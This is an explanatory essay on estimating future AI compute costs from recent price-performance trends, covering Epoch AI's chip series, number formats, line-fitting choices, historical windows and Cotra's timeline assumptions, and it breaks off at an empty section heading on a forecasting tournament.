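# Estimating future compute costs from recent price trends

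## The rule and the quantities it concerns

Estimating future compute costs means working out what a given amount of computation will cost in a later year. A typical question is what a calculation that costs $10 million today will cost in five years. "Compute" is the usual word in AI research for the amount of calculation. The price of compute has fallen for decades, though not at a constant rate. Many forecasters assume it will keep falling at its recent rate, and make little or no use of chip makers' published plans for future products.

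The rule they follow is this: unless the design of chips changes, the recent rate of price decline is the best starting estimate of the future rate. As a formula,

price in *t* years = price today ÷ (1 + *g*)^*t*

where *g* is the recent yearly growth in the computing speed that a dollar buys. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI and its hardware, puts *g* at about 49% for AI chips sold since 2023. Five years at that rate multiply what a dollar buys by about 7.3, so the $10 million calculation would cost roughly $1.4 million in dollars of constant value.

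The rule does not guarantee that result. It is a default that a forecaster keeps until there is specific evidence for a different number, such as a shortage that has already raised prices or a newly designed chip that buyers can already order at a much lower price per calculation. A general feeling that progress must soon stall or speed up is not enough reason to change the number.

AI Impacts (2017), a research project on AI forecasting, argued that the trend in computing power per dollar is useful for predictions because it is important and regular. It added that a primary way for such predictions to go wrong is for prices to leave the trend. It also reported that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold roughly every four years over the previous quarter century, but that in the data up to 2017 the cheapest hardware was taking 10 to 16 years to improve by as much. Applying the rule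 therefore requires choosing how far back "recent" goes.

### Units

The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which Our World in Data describes as a single arithmetic calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

FLOP counts floating-point operations, and FLOP/s measures how many are performed per second. An accelerator is a chip for the kinds of calculation AI needs, such as a graphics processor (GPU) or Google's TPU. Nvidia's H100, a GPU released in 2022, performs about 990 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). These are the peak speeds on the specification sheet. Real jobs reach only a share of the peak, called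 utilisation, which Epoch AI assumes is 20 to 60% for large training runs.

Price-performance is the peak speed that a dollar buys, after adjustment for inflation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks it in FLOP/s per dollar. The H100 gives about 38 billion FLOP/s per dollar with 16-bit numbers, at the $26,000 price that Epoch AI uses for 2025. With 8-bit numbers it gives 76 billion, so a price-performance figure means little without its number format. To account for this, Epoch AI calculated its 49% figure by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number.

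Published sources report the same growth in several forms. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a regularly updated dashboard, gives the growth in chip performance per dollar as 1.49 times a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years, and 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. At this rate, a tenfold gain (one order of magnitude) takes a little under six years. If a dollar buys 49% more computation each year, the price of a fixed calculation falls by about 33% a year, not 49%.

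### From the price of compute to the bill

Cheaper compute does not have to mean smaller bills. The compute bill is the total number of dollars that a job, a company or a year costs in computation, and it follows from an identity:

compute bill = operations needed ÷ (operations bought per dollar × utilisation)

"Operations bought per dollar" assumes that the chip runs at peak speed for as long as its owner keeps it, so it equals price-performance multiplied by the chip's working life in seconds. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) used this identity to estimate the training cost of 124 systems, assuming a working life of two years and a utilisation of 35%.

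For example, a dollar spent on an H100 at the 2025 price buys about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations over two years (about 63 million seconds) at peak speed, or 8.4 × 10¹⁷ at 35% utilisation. At that utilisation, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $120 million for the chips alone. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 costs $24,000 to $48,000 including servers and networking. At the upper end, the same run costs about $220 million, before electricity and staff.

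Cost estimates also depend on which expenses are counted. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million, counting energy and only the value that the hardware lost during the run. Buying that hardware cost an estimated $800 million. The first figure is relevant to the economics of a single run and the second to who can afford to enter the business, but a forecast has to use the same measure throughout.

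Since the identity is a division, growth rates divide too. If utilisation and working life stay constant, the bill grows by the growth in operations divided by the growth in price-performance. The compute that goes into training frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and 5 ÷ 1.49 is about 3.4. The dashboard's own figure for the growth of training costs is 3.5 times a year. (The close match probably owes something to luck, because the price-performance series begins only in 2023.)

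Whole machines show the same pattern. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months while their hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 each year, so buyers spent more even though they got more performance per dollar. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that compute spending at the AI developer Anthropic grows fourfold a year.

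The rule about price trends applies to only one term of the identity, operations per dollar. Estimating future spending also requires a forecast of how many operations people will want, and that number has been growing much faster than operations per dollar.

### The price of a model's output

Many customers of AI companies buy a model's output rather than compute itself, and they pay by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The price of a token depends on the price of an operation, the number of operations the model needs to produce the token, and the seller's margin. Better software and more efficient models cut the number of operations even when the hardware stays the same.

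For this reason the price of a given quality of output has fallen much faster than the price of compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of running language models on benchmarks, which are standard tests, from April 2024 into late 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. To estimate how much of this came from better algorithms, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone may host, because competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about three a year. This estimate is rough because it assumes that hosts of open models earn thin margins, but hardware clearly explains only part of the fall.

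A forecaster who confused the two prices and used the output rate for compute would be wrong by a factor of over 400 after five years. A fivefold yearly gain compounds to more than 3,000-fold in that time, while the 49% yearly gain for chips compounds to 7.3-fold.

A low price per token also doesn't guarantee a low cost per task. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, so they can cost more per question even when each token is cheaper. In Gundlach and colleagues' dataset, the cost of running a full benchmark stayed flat or rose because newer models were larger and used more tokens.

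### Roadmaps and changes of design

A hardware roadmap is a published plan of future chips or manufacturing steps, from one company or the whole industry. It describes products but not their prices, so a forecaster who uses one to estimate how much compute buyers will get for a dollar still has to supply the price.

The rule applies "unless the design of chips changes". Most changes to chips are new generations, each the next product in a line that works in broadly the same way. A new generation does not suspend the rule, because the trend is made up of such steps. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell generation followed the H100's, and by Epoch AI's figures two of its chips, the GB200 and the GB300, have 1.76 and 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar. Price-performance across all AI chips sold was nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell.

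A change in chip architecture is more fundamental. Architecture is the way a chip arranges its calculating units and memory, and it can change while the transistors stay the same. AI researchers made such a change when they moved from general-purpose processors (CPUs) to GPUs, which carry out many calculations at once. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay on forecasting hardware progress, places chips on a scale from flexible to efficient, with CPUs at the flexible end, GPUs further along, and chips built for a single application at the efficient end.

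Google's TPU is more specialised than a GPU. In Epoch AI's data, one version, the v6e, has 5.88 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100 GPU. Part of that gap arises because the TPU's price is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the H100's is a sale price that includes Nvidia's margin.

The distinction between a generation and an architecture is unclear. A new generation of GPU may add circuits for shorter number formats, which a forecaster could call either routine progress or a change of design. Epoch AI's 2023 interactive model of AI timelines handles this by adding a separate term to the GPU trend for gains from specialisation, capped at 250-fold.

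A new computing paradigm would change the physical basis of computation. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists mechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors as the paradigms before integrated circuits, which have dominated for about 50 years. It names optical and quantum computing as possible successors. A rate measured on silicon chips is weak evidence about optical computers.

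People often confuse the rule with Moore's law, which is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Moore's law doesn't cover speed or price, so it doesn't reflect what a better architecture can do with the same transistors.

### Why AI forecasters need the number

Many models of AI timelines, which forecast when AI will reach some level of ability, convert dollars into operations. The forecaster estimates how many operations it would take to train the system, then finds the year when somebody could afford them. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces compute-based forecasts back to Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction, which was based on how many operations per second the human brain performs. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a comparable system, and assumed that the number of operations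 a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years.

Epoch AI's interactive model converts money into compute by multiplying spending on a training run by the operations a dollar buys, about 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2023. It then adjusts the product for better algorithms. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* uses a similar step to project model counts. In its projection, chip speed grows about 1.4 times a year and chip prices rise more slowly, so price-performance grows 1.3 times a year in the median case. The projection does not try to model extreme changes in hardware, so it in effect applies the rule together with its condition.

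Some forecasters estimate future compute without using dollar prices. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI, projects that chip efficiency will grow by a factor of 1.35 a year and chip production by a factor of 1.65, so total compute will grow by a factor of about 2.25. This method works for projecting the world's stock of compute, but it doesn't show how much any one buyer can afford.

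Forecasters who use the price of compute are often more uncertain about another input. In Epoch AI's projection, plausible values for hardware efficiency and for the length of training runs span a factor of three to ten, while those for investment in the largest training run span a factor of about 300 by 2030.

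## How the recent price trend is measured

Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year is the slope of a line fitted to three years of chip sales. To produce such a figure, a researcher chooses which chips to count, a price for each, a measure of speed, a number format and a correction for inflation, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the result. Researchers mostly agree on fitting a line but disagree about the earlier choices, and their results imply doubling times from 1.3 years to about five.

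### Choosing the chips

Epoch AI's 2026 series covers 24 accelerators, most of them from Nvidia, AMD and Google, from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the speed of all the chips sold and divides it by the dollars that buyers spent:

performance per dollar in a quarter = Σ (TPP*ᵢ* × units*ᵢ*) ÷ Σ (price*ᵢ* × units*ᵢ*)

The sums run over chip models *i*, and "units" is the number of each model sold that quarter. Total processing performance (TPP) is peak speed times bits per number.

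The result is an average weighted by spending on each chip. Of the roughly $60 billion that buyers spent in the last quarter of 2025, about $32 billion went to Nvidia's GB300 and $15.5 billion to its GB200. The average performance per dollar was therefore 2.3 times that of an H100, almost the same as the GB300's own figure. Google's TPU v6e has by far the best performance per dollar in the table, but it accounted for less than 3% of spending and hardly moved the average.

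Older studies usually gave each hardware model one data point, regardless of how many units were sold. Epoch AI did this in 2022 with 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). Only 26 of those GPUs were on its list of models commonly used to train AI systems, and for these the doubling time was 2.07 years. Epoch AI trusted the 2.46-year estimate more because it suspected that the shorter one partly reflected AI laboratories switching to better GPUs rather than hardware improving faster.

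The 2026 series counts that kind of switch as a gain. This is reasonable for measuring what buyers got for their money, but it makes the series harder to extrapolate, because buyers can move from one generation to the next only once.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, used a narrower dataset of 102 GPUs that NVIDIA made for data centres from the mid-2000s to 2025. They argue that broader datasets give too much weight to devices that few AI companies use. They also found that annual growth in performance per dollar was two to three percentage points lower for the fastest GPU of each year than for the whole dataset, because rising prices more than offset the fastest chips' quicker gains in performance.

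Weighting by spending is difficult because chip companies don't consistently publish how many units they sell. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database that supplies the weights, estimates the numbers from earnings reports, analysts and news coverage, and in most of its 90% intervals the upper bound is about twice the lower. Weighting by spending also lets events that have little to do with technology affect the average. For example, American export restrictions lowered it in late 2024 and early 2025, when about a tenth of spending went to the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for export under those restrictions. The H20 has about a third of the H100's performance per dollar.

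### Choosing a price and correcting for inflation

Long price series usually use a chip's launch price, since it is often the only price on record. For recent AI chips, even the launch price is hard to find. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia typically announces no official price for its best data-centre GPUs, which large customers buy in negotiated bulk deals. They had to leave about a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis.

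Epoch AI estimated the transaction prices in its 2026 series from reported deals, executives' statements and the value of orders. With one exception, it fixes each chip's price at what buyers paid when the chip began to ship in volume, so the series leaves out later discounts. The exception is the combined H100 and H200 line, whose price Epoch AI lowers from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

Launch prices and later prices can give quite different trends. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) compared GPUs' release prices with their "active" prices, at which online shops later sold them, using 38,138 price points for 352 models. For calculations with 32-bit numbers, the price of the cheapest hardware fell at a rate of tenfold every 12.5 years by release prices, but every 17 years by active prices. Different starting dates explained only part of the gap. Active prices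 also rose in 2017, which AI Impacts attributes to demand from cryptocurrency miners. A list of release prices would not show such a rise.

Hourly cloud rental prices for chips are another possible measure, though none of these studies uses them. Rental prices also cover electricity, buildings and the cloud company's margin, so they can change for reasons unrelated to the chip.

The measured trend can also depend on what the price includes. The 2026 series counts only the accelerator card or module. For an earlier chart, Epoch AI divided the price of a whole eight-GPU server by eight, so the price per chip included a share of the cost of the server and its internal connections. If those extra costs grow at a different rate from chip prices, the two methods give different trends.

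Adjusting for inflation has a smaller effect on the measured trend. Epoch AI converts spending into constant dollars with the consumer price index; without this, its growth rate would be 45% instead of 49%. The earlier chart used a producer price index for the data industry. Our World in Data chose the consumer index because no index exists for AI goods as a whole, and because it shows what else the money could have bought. Del Sozzo and colleagues do not adjust prices for inflation but invite readers to do so, so their rates are probably two or three percentage points lower than they would be in constant dollars.

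### Choosing a measure of speed

All these estimates use peak speed, which manufacturers publish for nearly every chip, but a real job may depend on something else. Del Sozzo and colleagues also tracked memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. Bandwidth per dollar grew only about 8% a year, compared with 41% for 16-bit calculation speed. The cost of a job that spends most of its time waiting for memory has therefore fallen much more slowly than the usual figures suggest.

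Peak speed can also understate progress. According to Epoch AI's publications list, *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit calculation grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from a new index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Both figures describe the same hardware, bought with the same money, so performance per dollar would also have risen faster on the new index.

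### Number formats

The choice of number format has changed the measured trend more than any other choice. AI Impacts estimated in 2020 that prices were falling tenfold in about 17 years for 32-bit calculations, 10 years for 16-bit calculations and 5 years for 16-bit "fused multiply-adds". A fused multiply-add does a multiplication and an addition in one step, and Nvidia had recently added units called tensor cores that do many of them at once. AI Impacts warned that 16-bit prices might be falling faster only because 16-bit calculation was catching up as designers gave it more of the chip's area, and not because of more fundamental progress.

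Del Sozzo and colleagues found the same ordering with newer data. Performance per dollar grew 31% a year at 32 bits and 41% at 16 bits. The 16-bit rate rises to 50% with sparsity, a feature that doubles peak speed when at least half the numbers are zero in a fixed pattern. Many jobs don't meet that condition, so the rates without sparsity are safer to use.

Del Sozzo and colleagues treat tensor cores as the successor to the older calculating units and let the series jump from one to the other. Epoch AI's earlier studies kept the two separate, which largely explains why Epoch AI found 16-bit speed growing 36% a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues found 62%. The jump was large. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that moving from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit numbers on tensor cores increased speed tenfold.

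Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, fitted two price trends to Epoch AI's hardware dataset to work out when generating an AI image again becomes cheaper than storing it. At 16-bit precision, the price of a given speed fell 30% a year, so a dollar bought 43% more speed each year, close to the 41% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found. When they instead priced each GPU at the lowest-precision number format its tensor cores support, the price fell about 41% a year, because each new format brought a sharp drop.

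The gap between the 30% and 41% rates comes almost entirely from using fewer bits per number. Over the eight years from Nvidia's P100 (2016) to its B200 (2024), the gap compounds to a factor of 3.9. Going from 16 bits to 4 halves the length of each number twice, and each halving roughly doubles a chip's speed, so this change alone should give a factor of about four. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the common formats today use 8 or 4 bits and have little or no room to shrink further. Zheng and colleagues used the 30% rate for their forecast, which seems right, since the 41% rate could continue only if formats kept shrinking.

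Even the 16-bit rate includes a one-time gain from the introduction of tensor cores. The P100, which had none, cost $5,700 and performed about 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or $300 per trillion. Zheng and colleagues give $92 for its successor, the V100 of 2017, which had them, and $18 for the B200. More than half of the proportional improvement came after the V100, but it took seven years, with the price falling about 21% a year. A forecaster who expects no second gain of this kind should perhaps use a rate nearer to 21% than to 30%.

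Apparent gains are largest when a comparison mixes number formats without saying so. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, holds that the speed of AI chips grows far faster than Moore's law would suggest. In 2024 Nvidia presented a version that claims a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second for the P100 to 20,000 trillion for the B200. But the P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers, and the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. At 16 bits without sparsity, the B200 reaches 2,250 trillion, a gain of about 120-fold. Both gains are in speed and do not account for the B200's much higher price.

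### Fitting the line

If price-performance grows at a constant rate, its logarithm rises in a straight line. The researcher therefore fits

ln(price-performance) = *a* + *b* × *t*

with *t* in years, choosing *a* and *b* to make the squared distances between the line and the data as small as possible. The slope *b* gives the yearly growth rate, e^*b* − 1, and the doubling time, ln 2 ÷ *b*. For Epoch AI's twelve quarters *b* is about 0.40. The growth rate is then e^0.40 − 1, or 49%, and the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ 0.40, or 1.7 years.

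Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 36% to 66% a year, or doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years. It obtained the interval by bootstrapping, which means refitting the line to many random resamples of the data. The interval reflects the scatter of the quarters around the line, but it is little help in judging how typical these three years were, because resampling cannot add changes of chip generation that the data do not contain.

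The estimated growth rate also depends on how the line is fitted. Performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in the first quarter to 1.4 × 10¹² in the last, a factor of 2.5 in two and three-quarter years. A line between those two points gives growth of only 40% a year. The least-squares line is steeper because the data are nearly flat at first, climb quickly and then level off again.

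People also make mistakes when they convert a gain in performance per dollar into a fall in price. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it reported that leading chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, which means that the price of a calculation fell by 23% a year. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted their prices for a 30% yearly fall, which is equivalent to a 43% gain per dollar, and cited a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that appears to be the same one. Over five years, the two rates produce prices that differ by a factor of 1.6. The effect on Gundlach and colleagues' results is modest, though, and the 43% gain happens to agree with the later 16-bit studies.

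### Growth in spurts

The line fitted to the 2026 series matches hardly any part of it, because growth sped up in mid-2024. Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. Chips bought in 2024 averaged 23% better performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 averaged 91% better than those bought in 2024.

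Most of this gain comes from buyers replacing one chip with another. The performance per dollar of the H100 line rose by only a quarter in three years, through price cuts and general inflation. Nvidia's Blackwell chips went from no recorded sales in mid-2024 to 20% of spending in the last quarter of that year, 47% in the next quarter and 79% by the end of 2025. By then there was little left to replace, and average performance per dollar rose by only 2 or 3% between the last two quarters. Another gain of the same size would need a new generation of chips, or a large shift towards cheaper ones such as Google's.

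Part of the jump benefits only workloads that can use 4-bit numbers. Multiplying speed by bits usually makes number formats comparable, because halving the bits doubles the speed. The newest Blackwell chips are an exception. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300, a close relative of the GB300, at 14,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers but only 4,500 trillion with 8-bit numbers, a ratio of about three. Epoch AI says the GB300 has roughly 200 times the P100's performance, which is correct only at the 4-bit speed, so its series appears to use that speed. A rough refit of Epoch AI's quarterly table with the GB300 at its 8-bit speed gives growth of about 40% a year instead of 49%.

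The end date of the data makes an even larger difference. Suppose a job costs $100 million today. If compute per dollar grows 6% a year, the rate from a line fitted in mid-2024, the same job will cost $75 million in five years. If it keeps doubling every year, as it has since then, the job will cost about $3 million. The line through all twelve quarters gives $14 million.

### What the differences amount to

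We can compare the other estimates by applying them to the same $100 million job. The table lists all rates as gains per dollar, however the source reported them, and the last column assumes that each rate continues for five years.

| Estimate | Speed measured | Gain per dollar, yearly | Doubling time | Cost after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026 series | Peak speed × bits, weighted by spending | 49% | 1.7 years | $14 million |
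| Zheng and colleagues | Lowest native format | 69% | 1.3 years | $7 million |
| Zheng and colleagues | 16-bit | 43% | 1.9 years | $17 million |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years | $18 million |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years | $26 million |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 32-bit | 33% | 2.5 years | $24 million |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | 16-bit fused multiply-add | 58% | 1.5 years | $10 million |
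| AI Impacts, 2020 | 16-bit | 26% | 3.0 years | $32 million |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | 32-bit | 15% | 5.1 years | $51 million |

A tenfold fall every 12 years, which is close to what AI Impacts found for 32-bit calculation at release prices, would give $38 million.

Estimates agree more closely when the studies measure similar things. The two 16-bit estimates from 2026 are $1 million apart. At 32 bits, Epoch AI's 2022 study and Del Sozzo and colleagues get $24 million and $26 million, although the first used GPUs of all kinds up to 2021 and the second used only Nvidia's data-centre models up to 2025. AI Impacts is the outlier at 32 bits. It tracked the cheapest hardware on sale, while the others tracked the average model. Epoch AI's 2022 study also found slower progress, with price-performance doubling every 2.95 years, when it included only the GPU with the best price-performance in each month.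 AI Impacts used active prices, which slowed its trend further.

The effect of number format appears even within a single source. In *What you need to know about AI chips*, Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years across chip generations, which would be about a fivefold increase between 2016 and 2022. It also reports that the H100, released in 2022, performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, released in 2016. Tensor cores and shorter number formats probably account for most of the difference between the two figures.

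The future cost of a job that has to run in a fixed number format should be estimated using the rate for that format. A 16-bit job that costs $100 million today would then cost $17 million or $18 million in five years. The 2026 series gives $14 million, but that estimate also assumes that the owner buys the same mix of chips as the rest of the market and can use 4-bit numbers where the newest chips are fastest.

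## Which stretch of the past to extrapolate

The start date of a price series affects a forecast as much as its end date does. In 2017 AI Impacts found that the price of computation had recently been falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, after a quarter century in which it fell tenfold every four years. At the faster rate, a job that costs $100 million today would cost about $5.6 million in five years. At the slower rates, it would cost between $32 million and $49 million. A forecaster has to choose one of these rates or combine them.

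### The slowdown of the 2010s

AI Impacts measured the recent rate in two ways. The first used peak 32-bit speeds and launch prices, mostly from Wikipedia, for Nvidia and AMD GPUs and Xeon Phi processors. Speed per dollar had risen by between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order of magnitude in ten, which gives the range of 10 to 16 years per tenfold fall in price. The second used Passmark, a benchmark whose website lists the most cost-effective GPUs on sale. AI Impacts retrieved old copies of the list and took the 95th percentile of the top 50 to exclude outliers at the top. This measure doubled every 3.7 years, or rose tenfold every 12 years.

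Neither series slowed down between 2011 and 2017. The slowdown appears only in comparison with older series, which used somewhat different measures, so part of it could come from the change of measure. Grace (2017) considered this explanation in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* and thought it probably wrong.

Grace also explained why a recent trend is harder to measure than a long one. Over a century, computing power per dollar has risen by ten or fifteen orders of magnitude, so the trend is visible even if each data point is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Over a few years, the gain may be only half an order of magnitude, and errors of that size would hide it. AI Impacts warned that its remaining errors were probably biased towards believable results, because it had searched for mistakes when a result looked unbelievable.

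Later prices allow a rough check of AI Impacts' two rates. According to figures from Zheng and colleagues, the price of a given 16-bit speed fell about 5.1-fold between Nvidia's V100 of 2017 and its B200 of 2024. Over seven years, it would have fallen 2.7-fold to 5.0-fold at the recent rate and 56-fold at the older one. The recent rate was clearly closer, although AI Impacts had measured 32-bit speed.

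The result changes if the comparison starts one year earlier, with the P100. The fall is then about 17-fold in eight years, while the recent rate implies at most 6.3-fold. Most of the difference is the one-time gain from tensor cores. The recent rate therefore worked well between chips of broadly similar design but badly across a change of design, as expected from the rule's condition.

### Eighty years of uneven growth

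Longer records show that the pace has changed several times. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reviewed four datasets. Three of them measure speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), an older unit, or something close to it. All three show speed per dollar growing tenfold every 5 to 5.6 years since the 1940s, but two draw on the same early data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. For speed measured in floating-point operations, the more reliable of the two available estimates is a tenfold gain per dollar every 7.7 years, with a 95% interval of 6.5 to 9.2.

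These averages cover decades with very different growth rates. The economist William Nordhaus, whose 2001 study is one of the four, found average growth of 55% a year since 1940. Growth was less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, and around 80% a year from 1980.

Someone in 1980 who extrapolated from the previous twenty years would have expected a dollar to buy at most 190 times as much computation by 2000. Growth of 80% a year gives about 127,000 times as much, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of nearly 700. Nordhaus's figures imply average growth of about 43% a year between 1940 and 1980. A forecast based on that longer period would have been closer, but still too low by a factor of about 100.

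A forecaster in 2011 would have made the opposite mistake by using the longer window. Growth of tenfold every four years implies a 32-fold gain by 2017, but the Passmark trend implies only about threefold. Neither short nor long windows have been reliably better, and the size of the error has depended on how much the pace changed afterwards.

### Cotra's compromise

Ajeya Cotra faced this choice in her 2020 report on AI timelines, in which she forecast prices as far as 2100. Hadshar quotes the main steps of Cotra's reasoning in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra considered the slower growth of 2008 to 2018 "probably more informative than older data" because it was fairly likely to reflect diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of computing paradigm, so she thought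 it made no sense to project the slow decade "over a period of time several times longer than that".

Her other evidence suggested faster progress than in the slow decade, when the doubling time was about 3.5 years. A technical adviser told her that Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was so much better than the V100 that a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years might fit. She also expected chips specialised for deep learning to bring a one-time gain of about sixfold within five to ten years. About threefold would come from spending less on moving data, and about twofold from using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

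Cotra chose a halving time of 2.5 years for the price of compute. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she described this as slightly faster than the trend from 2010 to 2018 and slightly slower than Moore's law. The number is a judgement, but it is consistent with her other assumptions. If price-performance doubles every 3.5 years and also gets a one-time sixfold gain, the average doubling time over the 20 years to 2040 is about 2.4 years.

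Her curve eventually levels off because she expected the gains she could foresee for silicon chips to run out. She thought some other kind of hardware would probably take prices past that limit in time, and she considered the forecast most solid up to about 2040. Hadshar quotes her as calling the hardware price forecasts the estimates in her report "most likely to be knowably mistaken", partly because she had not read the semiconductor industry's own technical forecasts.

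Her argument about length seems sound as far as it goes, and it applies to any window. Ten years of data can support a forecast for the next five or ten years, but only weakly support one for the next eighty.

### The case for a century-long curve

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that short windows are misleading. It starts from a chart of how much computing speed $1,000 has bought since 1900, taken from Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The post adds AMD's RX 7600, a $270 graphics card from 2023, and finds that it is still on trend.

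Kurzweil's curve bends upwards even on the chart's logarithmic scale, so the doubling time keeps getting shorter. By the post's estimate, it was 0.93 years in 2023. If the curve continues, compute will be roughly 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with about 10 times cheaper under a plain exponential.

The argument for the century-long curve is that each computing technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A trend fitted only to GPUs covers one such cycle and leaves out whatever comes next, while a century of data already includes the effect of several changes of technology. This is a good reason to doubt a GPU trend over thirty or fifty years. It is a much weaker reason over seven years, because a new technology would have to reach the market almost at once, and the post's author did not know how a 1,000-fold gain could happen.

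The curve is also uncertain. The author said in the comments that the formula was an "eyeballed" fit to Kurzweil's own line. A constant doubling time of 0.93 years would give a gain of about 185-fold in seven years, so a 1,000-fold gain in that time requires an average doubling time of 0.7 years.

One commenter, a former chip designer, found the opposite pattern in Wikipedia's list of cheap hardware. A 100-fold gain starting in 1997 took six years, the next took nine, and the latest, which ends with the same RX 7600, took eleven. The doubling time lengthened from about 0.9 years to 1.7.

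Part of the upward bend comes from the slow early decades. In one of the datasets AI Impacts reviewed, a tenfold gain took about 20 years before the 1940s and about five years afterwards. A single increase in pace around 1940 would also bend a century-long chart upwards, even if growth were no longer accelerating.

### A check against 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI's 2026 series is a first test of these rates. In it, performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold from early 2023 to late 2025. The table shows the gain each rate implies over the same two and three-quarter years, including the 75-year trend of a tenfold gain every eight years, which AI Impacts also reported in 2017.

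| Basis of the forecast | Doubling time | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|
| Trend of 2011–2017 | 3.0 to 4.8 years | 1.5 to 1.9-fold |
| Previous 25 years | 1.2 years | 4.9-fold |
| Previous 75 years | 2.4 years | 2.2-fold |
| Cotra's compromise | 2.5 years | 2.1-fold |
| Plain exponential, tenfold by 2030 | 2.1 years | 2.5-fold |
| Century-long accelerating curve | 0.93 years, shortening | at least 7.8-fold |

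The plain exponential matches almost exactly, but the match depends on when the series ends. In mid-2024, before buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, every forecast in the table would have looked too high. The test is too coarse to distinguish 2.1-fold from 2.5-fold, but it does count against the accelerating curve, which implied a gain at least three times larger than the observed one.

If growth in performance per dollar accelerates, most of the gain comes late, so a small early gain does not rule out a large one by 2030. But if the doubling time had started at 0.93 years and shortened steadily enough to produce a 1,000-fold gain in seven years, the gain by late 2025 would already have been about tenfold, rather than the observed 2.5-fold. To reach 1,000-fold by 2030, performance per dollar would now have to double about every six months.

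The two measures also differ. Epoch AI takes a spending-weighted average of AI chips and adjusts for number format, while the post extends its chart with the 32-bit speed of one cheap consumer card. Consumer cards may have improved at a different rate from data-centre chips.

### Cotra's correction of the starting level

A price forecast also needs a starting level, and Cotra made a larger error there. In her 2020 report, she assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. With a doubling time of 2.5 years, that implies 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025. In 2022 she raised the starting level almost tenfold, which raised the 2025 figure to 3.8 × 10¹⁸.

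She gave three reasons, which Hadshar quotes:

- She had used the V100 as her reference chip, although it was about to be replaced. The A100, which came out just after her report, was two to three times as powerful per dollar.
- She had used the public rental price of a V100, about $1 an hour, but big companies paid two to three times less.
- She had assumed a utilisation of about one third, and it had since improved to perhaps 50%.

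Cotra got the correction by multiplying three factors: 2.5 for better chips, 2.5 for who is buying, and 1.5 for how well buyers use the hardware. A forecaster who knew the exact trend in chip prices could still get the last two wrong. Cotra didn't change the 2.5-year doubling time because she thought it had roughly held.

At that doubling time, a correction of this size equals about eight years of progress, so the original forecast would not have reached the corrected 2025 level until 2033.

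### The forecasting tournament

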